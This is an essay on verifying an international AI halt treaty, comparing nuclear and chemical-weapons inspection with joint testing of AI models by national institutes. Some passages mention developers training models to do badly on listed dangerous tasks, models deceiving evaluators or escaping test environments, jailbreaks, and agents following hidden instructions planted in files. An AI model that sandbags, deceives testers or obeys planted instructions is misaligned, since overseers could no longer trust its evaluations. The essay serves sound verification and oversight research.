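ABACC's most serious access dispute was over commercial secrets, and it was the IAEA that objected. Brazil was building an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. In April 2004 it barred IAEA inspectors from seeing many parts of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Brazil argued that the design was new and competitors could copy it. Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil feared having only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before an inspection.

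Brazil proposed that inspectors monitor the uranium going into and out of the machines. If 100 kilograms go in, 100 kilograms must come out as product and waste, or stay inside. The critics at Iran Watch replied that a screen could hide a second supply of uranium that would never appear in the books. They added that the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets.

The compromise fits that objection fairly well. Arms Control Today reported at the time that in October 2004 Brazil let the inspectors see pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. The inspectors could look for a hidden supply without seeing the bearings, because any such supply has to enter through a pipe. The IAEA accepted a deal on limited access (*Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, Arms Control Today, 2005).

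An AI developer could offer something similar, showing testers a model's inputs and outputs while hiding its weights. Inputs and outputs are much weaker evidence about a model than about a centrifuge plant, because a plant cannot produce more uranium than it receives, while a model's answers to one set of questions don't limit what it could do when given others.

### Samples, blanks and controls

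The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Inspectors investigating an alleged attack with the nerve agent sarin, for example, would collect soil, seal it and record everyone who handles it. The accused country may keep a portion of each sample to analyse itself. At least two OPCW-designated laboratories must examine any samples sent away for analysis.

According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, each laboratory receives three unlabelled containers. One holds the real sample, one holds a control whose contents the OPCW knows, and one is a blank that should contain nothing suspicious. A laboratory that misses the chemical in the control is careless or unwilling to find it. If it reports a nerve agent in the blank, its equipment is contaminated or it is too eager to find one.

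Laboratories also have to qualify through proficiency tests. In *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, counts 30 designated laboratories in 25 countries. In a proficiency test, a laboratory gets six samples and has 15 days to identify what the organisers added. In slides for a 2026 conference, Atas lists the ways to fail outright, which include finding none of the accepted chemicals, submitting the report late, and reporting a chemical that isn't there.

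Under the current rule, a laboratory normally has to take at least one test a year to stay designated, and it needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests (OPCW, 2026). A laboratory that performs badly may be temporarily suspended or lose its designation (OPCW, 2023).

The control sample and the requirement of a second laboratory limit leniency toward a laboratory's own country, while the blank sample and the failing grade for a false positive limit severity toward a rival. Few arrangements in other fields punish both errors, and fewer measure them. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced re-checks, but nobody tested whether they would report a violation at a plant known to be clean.

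One weakness of proficiency tests is that laboratories know they are being tested. The scientist in charge at Livermore told Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* that staff grow anxious and prepare their instruments as the date nears. Livermore also noted in its exercise that the official tests labelled which container was the blank, unlike a real investigation. A good grade therefore shows what a laboratory can find when it tries, but does not show whether it would try as hard with a sample that embarrassed its own government. The unlabelled control is the better safeguard in that case.

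The control samples have caused a dispute. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical agent, which pointed away from Russia. The OPCW answered that the substance came from a control its own laboratory had prepared. The explanation was convincing to anyone who understood the procedure, but the public could not check it because the laboratory reports were confidential.

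### The inspection nobody has requested

Laboratories can only analyse what inspectors bring them, and routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, less than six months before the Salisbury poisoning. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, likewise argues that AI developers' own reports do not replace outside verification.

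To deal with undeclared sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. The accused country has no right to refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, so an accused government needs 31 votes to protect itself. Under the MIRI draft of an AI treaty, a member seems able to protect itself with only its own vote.

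No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The experience with Russia and Syria makes it hard to believe that this is only because the threat of inspection keeps members compliant. Accusers probably also expect a request to hurt them. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, the accused could clear the site before inspectors got in, and a request might lead to a demand for an inspection in return. Britain suspected Russia after the Salisbury poisoning, but it invited the OPCW to take samples in England instead of requesting an inspection in Russia.

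Accurate chemical analysis also doesn't settle who used a weapon. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations, which had blamed the Syrian government for an attack that April. In June 2018 OPCW members voted to let its staff identify those responsible for attacks, over Russian and Syrian objections. The two sides had agreed on which substance was used but still disputed who had used it. In AI testing, both sides could likewise accept a log of a model breaking into a network and still disagree about whether the break-in meets the treaty's threshold.

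### One set of measurements, many judges

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 specific states, but eight have not ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. The full network is planned to have 16 laboratories and 321 stations, which record tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

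Seismic stations in many countries pick up the waves from an underground explosion and send the data to a centre in Vienna, which works out the time, place and strength of the event. The centre gives members the raw data and a bulletin of its findings. It does not declare that a country has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to each state.

A government cannot easily be lenient toward itself in nuclear test monitoring, because most of the stations that would detect its test are in other countries. The network recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. Stations on a government's own territory are more vulnerable to interference. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped transmitting. Russia replied that sending data was voluntary, but every member could see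 that the data was missing.

Shared data also makes unfounded accusations harder to sustain. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a weapon at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Seismic records placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres away, and a panel of outside experts who reviewed the case for the CIA concluded that it almost certainly was not nuclear. Other scientists had the records too, so the accusation did not last. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said Russia had probably conducted very small tests. This dispute has been harder to resolve because the monitoring network can miss explosions that small.

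Letting each state judge the data for itself makes it easier for rivals to join, but a collective halt trigger needs an agreed finding, which this rule would not produce. If America saw danger in the shared data and China did not, the halt would not be triggered. Once the test ban is in force, however, states would decide jointly whether to inspect a suspicious site. An inspection would need 30 of 51 votes to go ahead, the reverse of the chemical weapons rule.

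An AI treaty with many members could use both rules. A short pause for retesting could begin automatically unless three quarters of the members voted against it, while a long halt would need a majority in favour. A lenient home country would then struggle to block the retest, and a hostile rival could not impose a long halt alone. A treaty between only the United States and China could not work this way, because neither country could outvote the other. ABACC, in which each side has two votes, has the same problem and relies on the IAEA as a third party.

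### Two copies of one model

A model's weights can be copied exactly, whereas a chemical sample gets used up and its halves may differ slightly. Two testing bodies could each receive the same frozen version of a model and confirm that their copies match by comparing a short code computed from the weights. A third body could repeat the tests months later.

But a government that receives a copy of a model's weights can run and modify the model as it likes, whereas a chemist can't make a weapon from a gram of contaminated soil. So two countries would probably have to keep the copies in a place they both control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, linked to special checking hardware in ordinary data centres. The centre would run agreed computations on secret data without revealing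 it.

Such tools are necessary because an inspector with a scale can't check a computation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, someone in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is calculating. The checking would have to be done by approved code, as in a trusted execution environment, which Lawfare says could let the United States and China check each other without giving up secrets. The Oxford researchers think this already works on a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, but that the most sensitive ones would need serious investment in security.

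Testing a model this way also conflicts with elicitation. A good tester reads an answer, changes the prompt, adds a tool and tries again, and can't plan these steps in advance. If the developer's government has to approve each new program, it can delay or refuse the ones it fears. If it doesn't require approval, it can't be sure the tester isn't smuggling out secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust might do the testing and reveal only its conclusions. The system could improvise inside the protected computer, but each government would first have to believe that the other had not trained it to be lenient.

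### Unequal effort on equal copies

Two competent laboratories that analyse the same soil should find the same chemicals, but two competent teams testing identical copies of a model may find different capabilities, because the results depend on elicitation. One team might get the model to complete 10 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks, while the other reaches 60 percent after weeks of extra work.

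A second copy of the model is most useful for checking the higher figure. The second team can give its prompts and tools to the first, which can run them on its own copy. If the attacks succeed there too, the home government can no longer attribute the result to a hostile tester. If they fail repeatedly, the accusation looks weak. A treaty could require a second body to reproduce any finding of a dangerous capability before the finding can halt training. No similar procedure can confirm that a model lacks a capability, so a second copy is more reliable for catching false accusations than missed dangers, unless someone else is willing to spend the extra weeks testing.

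Proficiency tests could show how often each body misses something. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden capability, or to deceive its users in certain situations, and give it to testers who don't know what is in it. Harmless models would serve as blanks. The figures below use the invented rates from the earlier three-tester example. In that example, the home tester reported 30 percent of dangerous models, the neutral tester 80 percent and the rival 95 percent, with false alarm rates of 1, 5 and 30 percent respectively.

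| Chance of passing the proficiency test | Home tester | Neutral tester | Rival tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 planted dangers and 3 blanks, no errors allowed | 2.6% | 44% | 29% |
| 10 of each, at least 6 dangers found and at most 2 false alarms | 4.7% | 96% | 38% |

A test as strict as the OPCW's, with so few models, would fail the neutral tester more than half the time. Chemists can demand nearly perfect scores because their methods rarely fail, but AI testing methods aren't yet that reliable. The longer test does much better, though it would need twenty specially prepared models for each round.

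The home tester might also pass by trying hard with the planted models and going easy on the leading domestic developer, whose model it would recognise even without a label. But a body that had found nine out of ten planted dangers could no longer blame a lack of skill for missing an obvious one at home. Outsiders could not tell whether the engineers who certified the 737 MAX had lacked skill or been lenient.

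### From a trace to a verdict

The chemists also don't have to decide what their results mean, because the convention lists the most dangerous chemicals and a laboratory only has to identify one. A treaty could partly do the same for AI capabilities by naming the tasks and the success rate that count as dangerous. If the limit is 10 of 20 listed attacks and a model completes 12, the testers have a measurement to report. But developers could train their models to do badly on the listed tasks, so part of the list would have to stay secret, and the members would have to trust whoever kept it.

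Nobody could write such a list for deception, because evidence of deception needs interpreting. The test-ban approach of sharing the evidence and leaving each state to judge it seems more realistic for these findings, though the halt would no longer be automatic. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. The developer's own engineers would often know whether a false report was a one-off, and a foreign tester could ask them.

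The most recent attempt to apply such precedents is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026 by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues). It draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify and where the limits lie. The researchers want governments to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They distinguish verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary, and warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They think arrangements acceptable to both sides would require more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

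A halt treaty rests on several claims, some much easier to make concrete than others. The claim that no data centre is running a training job above the limit is about chips and electricity, and the claim that a given copy is the model in training is about numbers that a computer can compare. A misalignment trigger depends on a harder claim, that the model does not deceive its users, which is about neither hardware nor numbers that a computer can compare.

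This also explains why some studies of arms control are more hopeful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI treaties would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. It considered AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Its conclusion is encouraging for checking whether everyone has stopped training, but much less so for deciding whether they should stop. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University notes that American institutions set the standards for American companies' models, and that verification cannot remove politics.

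### Practising before the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union tried out their measurement methods together before relying on them. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the strength of an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans did the same at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, which let the two sides compare their methods on the same explosions. In 1990, after agreeing on new verification rules, they ratified a treaty limiting the size of tests that they had signed in 1974. Relations also became much warmer in this period, so the experiment doesn't fully explain the ratification.

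Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for AI. The newsletter Amodo does the same in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It also mentions Project Vela, through which the United States began researching how to detect nuclear tests decades before the test ban. Amodo proposes that each side check narrow claims about the other's AI systems while the weights stay secret.

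An AI version could start with models whose weights are already public, since testing them reveals no secrets. American and Chinese testers would each test the same ten models, some with planted dangers, and exchange results on the same day. Both governments would learn how many dangers the other's testers miss when they have no company to protect. Moving on to a domestic champion's unreleased model would be much harder, but each side would have the other's practice results as a baseline. If one side's testers then found far less in their own country's models, the other side would have a specific reason to ask for a retest.

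## What AI testing across borders has shown so far

Governments have already tested AI models together a few times, though without China and without planted dangers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in 2024, has run three such exercises. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

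### Three institutes and one American model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta whose weights anyone can download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results. One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about a text, including some that can't be answered from it, to test whether the model invents an answer. The organisers knew that both were too easy to reveal much about the model, and chose them to practise working together.

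| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint checking | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics problems, Singapore at first counted almost three times as many wrong answers as the United States (10.1 percent against 3.6), although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way each program extracted the final answer. After the correction, the spread fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

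The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompts. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Both teams reported uncertainty of less than half a point, because they counted only random variation within a single method. A government comparing two such reports would see error margins that don't overlap and might conclude that somebody had cheated.

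If SQuAD2.0 had measured a dangerous capability, with a treaty threshold at 80, only the American testers would have reported that Meta's American model crossed it. They would have looked the strictest of the three, and a rule requiring two of the three to agree would not have triggered a halt. But a high score on SQuAD2.0 means fewer invented answers, so their extra effort made Meta's model look better. A tester who wanted to help a domestic company could therefore work hard on the reliability benchmarks and do the minimum on the cyberattack ones. Both choices would look like ordinary professional judgment, and in this exercise they probably were.

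### Ten languages, then agents

The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the network's members translated test questions on privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), producing 6,000 new prompts in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, an AI model graded the answers, and each member checked the grades in its own languages.

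The British team ran the cyber tests on Mistral Large, with 800 attempts at the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and 130,000 attempts at questions from a benchmark that France had built. France, the model's home country, therefore wrote most of the questions. This was sensible in an exercise that expressly made no judgment about safety, but under a treaty it would let the home country leave out whatever its own company did worst on.

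The human checkers disagreed about how to interpret answers, even though they had a detailed guide and had discussed the criteria at length. They had to make subjective judgments even within a single language, and some languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. The problem would be worse in judging deception, because testers would have no agreed guide to start from.

In the third exercise the network tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the sources of the tasks in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. There were 158 distinct tasks before translation, half on fraud and half on leaks. In some tasks the user asked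 for something harmful, and in others the request was innocent but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send out private data.

Agents did much worse than chat models had. In English they behaved safely in about 40 percent of tasks. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other, compared with roughly 99 percent in the earlier exercise. Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with the human graders on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the human graders because they missed inconsistencies. If every disagreement by the better judge had been lenient, an agent that people passed on 40 percent of tasks would have passed 63 percent with the judge.

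The AI judges' leniency has nothing to do with nationality. It still matters for a treaty, because a national body that replaced its human graders with an AI judge would grade a leading domestic developer more leniently without anyone having decided to. The true gap between the AI judges and the human graders may also be wider than reported, since the human graders could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked.

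In the cyber strand, the British, Australian and EU teams agreed on common settings for testing two models. They then varied the settings one at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), led to almost no extra successes. Making the output more random worsened one model's results and barely affected the other's. This is some evidence that results need not vary as widely as they did in the pilot if testers align their methods. UK AISI cautions that the exercise covered few models and variations and had little statistical power.

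One fault, bugs in the practice computers, would have mattered more in a real test. Agents ran into these bugs on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. If a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, 8 to 24 of its 60 failures would have involved a bug. If it would otherwise have solved all of those, its true score would be between 48 and 64. The organisers think the tasks could still be solved by other routes, so these figures are upper limits. But a tester reluctant to find that a domestic model is dangerous has little reason to fix bugs that lower the model's score.

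The United States took part in the analysis for the second exercise, but UK AISI does not list it among the participants in the third. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the later full report on the second exercise, does not list it as a participant either. The United States is still a member of the network, which met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. The guide advises outside evaluators on how to keep tests comparable and how to improve elicitation step by step. In a paper published alongside it, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, except that evaluators should withhold sensitive material such as test questions about biological or chemical weapons. That exception is reasonable, but it covers the tests that a halt would be most likely to depend on.

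### How one could measure home leniency

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI testers are more lenient toward models from their own country, and the joint exercises could not have done so. In the pilot the American team tested an American model, but because the pilot covered only one model, the results cannot show whether the team treats American models differently or writes longer prompts for every model. In the agent exercise the organisers replaced the models' names with letters, so outside readers cannot check whether any grader favoured a model from their own country. Graders also worked mainly in their own languages, so a difference between the Japanese and French grades could come from the graders or from how the model behaves in each language.

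Measuring favouritism properly takes at least two testers and two models. Suppose an American institute and a French one independently test an American model and a French model on the same hacking tasks. The American institute scores the American model at 30 percent and the French model at 40, while the French institute scores them at 38 and 36. The American model is 10 points behind in the American results and 2 points ahead in the French results. This 12-point difference can't come from one institute being generally stricter, or from one model being better at hacking. It is the sum of each institute's favouritism toward its own country's model and any severity toward the other's, plus noise. Separating these would take a third tester with no stake in the result.

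Noise makes leniency hard to detect. If choices of method shift each score at random by about 4 points, which is plausible given the pilot, the noise in a single comparison of this kind is about 8 points. Detecting a combined leniency of 4 points would then take about sixteen pairs of models, with both institutes testing every model. At eight frontier models a year, or four pairs, that would take four years.

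Aligning the methods beforehand would cut the time drastically. If the random shift fell to 1 point, a single pair of models might be enough. But testers who all use the same prompts, tools and time limits cannot vary their effort, and unequal effort is probably the main way a home tester would be lenient. The exercise would then show that the institutes can follow one protocol, but not how hard each tries when it designs its own tests. The network's exercises have moved steadily toward shared methods. It would help to keep one round in each exercise in which every institute works alone and to publish the differences, as the pilot did.

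### British tests of American models

British tests of American models come closest to routine testing by a country with less at stake than the developer's own. The American and British institutes published joint results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December, each before or around the model's release. They shared findings but ran partly different tests.

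The American institute gave Claude 40 public hacking challenges, of which it solved 13 (32.5 percent), one fewer than the best earlier model (35 percent). The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them its own, and Claude solved 36 percent of those at apprentice level, against 29 percent for the best comparison model. The home tester therefore found no sign of an advance in this dangerous capability, while the foreign tester did. The difference fits an expectation of leniency but is weak evidence for it, because the American conclusion depended on one challenge. Both institutes also found that known jailbreaks often got past the model's safeguards, a result neither government had an interest in hiding.

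Since then the British institute has published many unflattering findings about American companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute had tested. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to complete it at all.

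American testers have found faults in American systems too. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had discovered two security holes in its ChatGPT Agent that, used together, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within a day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Developers welcome such reports and their governments lose nothing by them, so these cases are weak evidence of how either body would behave if a report stopped training for months.

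Britain is not entirely neutral either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly in the hope of investment. Britain's testing institute also sees unreleased models only because developers let it, which gives it a reason to be lenient with all of them. It has still published adverse results, but whether it has withheld anything is unknown.

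### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the best place to look for harsher treatment of foreign rivals. The most detailed report, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and government agencies. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own computers without the company's consent.

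CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

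Critics had grounds for calling the exercise political. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it told the new body to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The president's AI Action Plan then asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for party talking points. CAISI did not test for any other government's narratives, so American models were unlikely to do badly on that part. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected that the report contained no evidence of hidden backdoors or of data being sent to China, and that it presented the ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat.

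The choice of comparison supports part of Hartford's complaint. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, and OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 percent. But Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, the American model from the network's pilot, complied with 96 percent. The weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models is therefore real, and a private team had found it earlier with another method. But the tester's choice of comparison affects whether it looks like a Chinese fault or one that some American models share.

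In CAISI's defence, it described its methods, and anyone can repeat the tests because the model's weights are public. A Chinese laboratory that thought 94 percent was inflated could publish its own figure. This is a better safeguard than most domestic testing offers.

Rivalry also doesn't always push a tester toward reporting danger. Under a halt treaty, being severe toward a foreign model would mean overstating its capabilities, but a government that wants its own industry to look ahead would rather understate them. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a smaller gap. Either side could have skewed its results in its own favor or, going by the pilot, both could have been honest. But if CAISI did understate the Chinese model's abilities, that would be a missed danger under a treaty. CAISI's findings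 that Chinese models are weak would make a capability trigger less likely to be met, while its findings that they are unsafe would make a misalignment trigger more likely to be met.

The Chinese government seems to have published no counterpart to these reports, but Chinese researchers have tested American models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of models from both countries and found that none crossed its "red lines" for unacceptable danger. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, has run a public monitoring platform since November 2025 that compares about 50 models from Chinese, American and European developers. Neither project looks like a campaign against American companies. Both mostly had to test the American models with the access customers have, whereas CAISI could obtain complete copies of DeepSeek's models.

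### What keeps foreign testers out

That asymmetry comes more from business decisions than from diplomacy. The leading Chinese companies have generally published their models' weights, while the leading American ones have generally kept theirs secret. OpenAI blocks access from China, and Anthropic doesn't sell there. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too useful to hackers for public release, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* recounts, and kept most outsiders from using it even as customers.

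Friendly countries can lose access too. In June 2026 a suspension shut foreign nationals out of some Anthropic models. Staff of the British institute are foreign nationals to the United States, so a restriction like this would immediately end cross-national testing of a model unless it exempted them, and the home government could withdraw the exemption. A treaty that relied on foreign testers would need to guarantee their access in its text, including during a security scare, when the home government would most want to suspend it.

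Accusations of copying further strain the relationship with China. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

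A foreign tester also sends a model many difficult questions and keeps the answers, much as in the exchanges that Anthropic complained of, but on a smaller scale. The British cyber tests in the network's second exercise involved about 131,000 attempts, less than 1 percent of the number of those exchanges. A treaty could therefore cap the number of questions and require the transcripts to be stored somewhere both sides control. But a cap would also limit how fully testers could draw out a model's capabilities, and a home government that disliked a foreign tester's progress would have good reason to argue for a lower cap.

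### Evaluators inside the laboratories

American developers have begun to give private evaluators access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier laboratories, and Anthropic committed to doing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

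*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it conceals. Anthropic is also setting up two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, currently including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

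Only days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what such evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The published terms give METR more freedom than that, though the company still chooses its evaluators. Gujarat's plants also once chose and paid their pollution auditors, with poor results. METR's right to object publicly to redactions partly remedies this, and a treaty could include the same right. A foreign tester that had to accept a redaction could then at least tell the other treaty members that something had been redacted.

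On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the president and American AI companies, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to more.

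Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, which addresses the complaint that outside testers get only a few days with a finished model. Embedding does much less to address concerns about evaluators' nationality. METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Goodfire are American. Apollo is British, as is Faculty, the Accenture business that is also working with Anthropic. None of them is, or reports to, a foreign government's testing body. A Chinese official would probably regard METR as another domestic tester, and a suspicious one might think it more dangerous than CAISI because its approval sounds independent.

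China has no matching arrangement. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI services to the public. A newer framework from a national standards committee lists the risks that models deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, and calls for developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and no current rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. In this respect, American testing depends on the developer's consent while Chinese testing depends on the state's authority, and each side can treat that difference as a reason to doubt the other's results.

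### Competitors testing each other

Companies have come closer than governments to testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own, but criticised GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for helping too readily with misuse. Because the two companies compete for the same customers, this is slight evidence against the idea that testers judge rivals too harshly. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish, which encouraged mutual restraint of the kind seen between Argentine and Brazilian inspectors. Bad results would not have triggered a halt, so neither company risked much by being fair.

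A more formal deal has not been confirmed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) summarises the contract as legally binding, with each company getting access to the other's commercial models and neither keeping the other's data. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, the deal would exclude unreleased models, and it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Even if they sign, testers would see only what a paying customer sees, so they could not test models still in training, which are the ones a halt trigger concerns.

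### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, and no others for the next two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University calls that gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the number of incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and they settled its outline in Washington that September.

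The White House and China's State Council published slightly different texts about their planned dialogue on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the White House version, the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese version, it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the exchange would take place "in November 2026", and the channel is for "AI incidents". Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither passage mentions testing. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

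On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in New York before travelling to the next summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), his prepared remarks said that Washington expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest that either government has come to proposing joint work on the tests themselves. However, it was only a US expectation, and sharing methods would not have let either country test the other's models.

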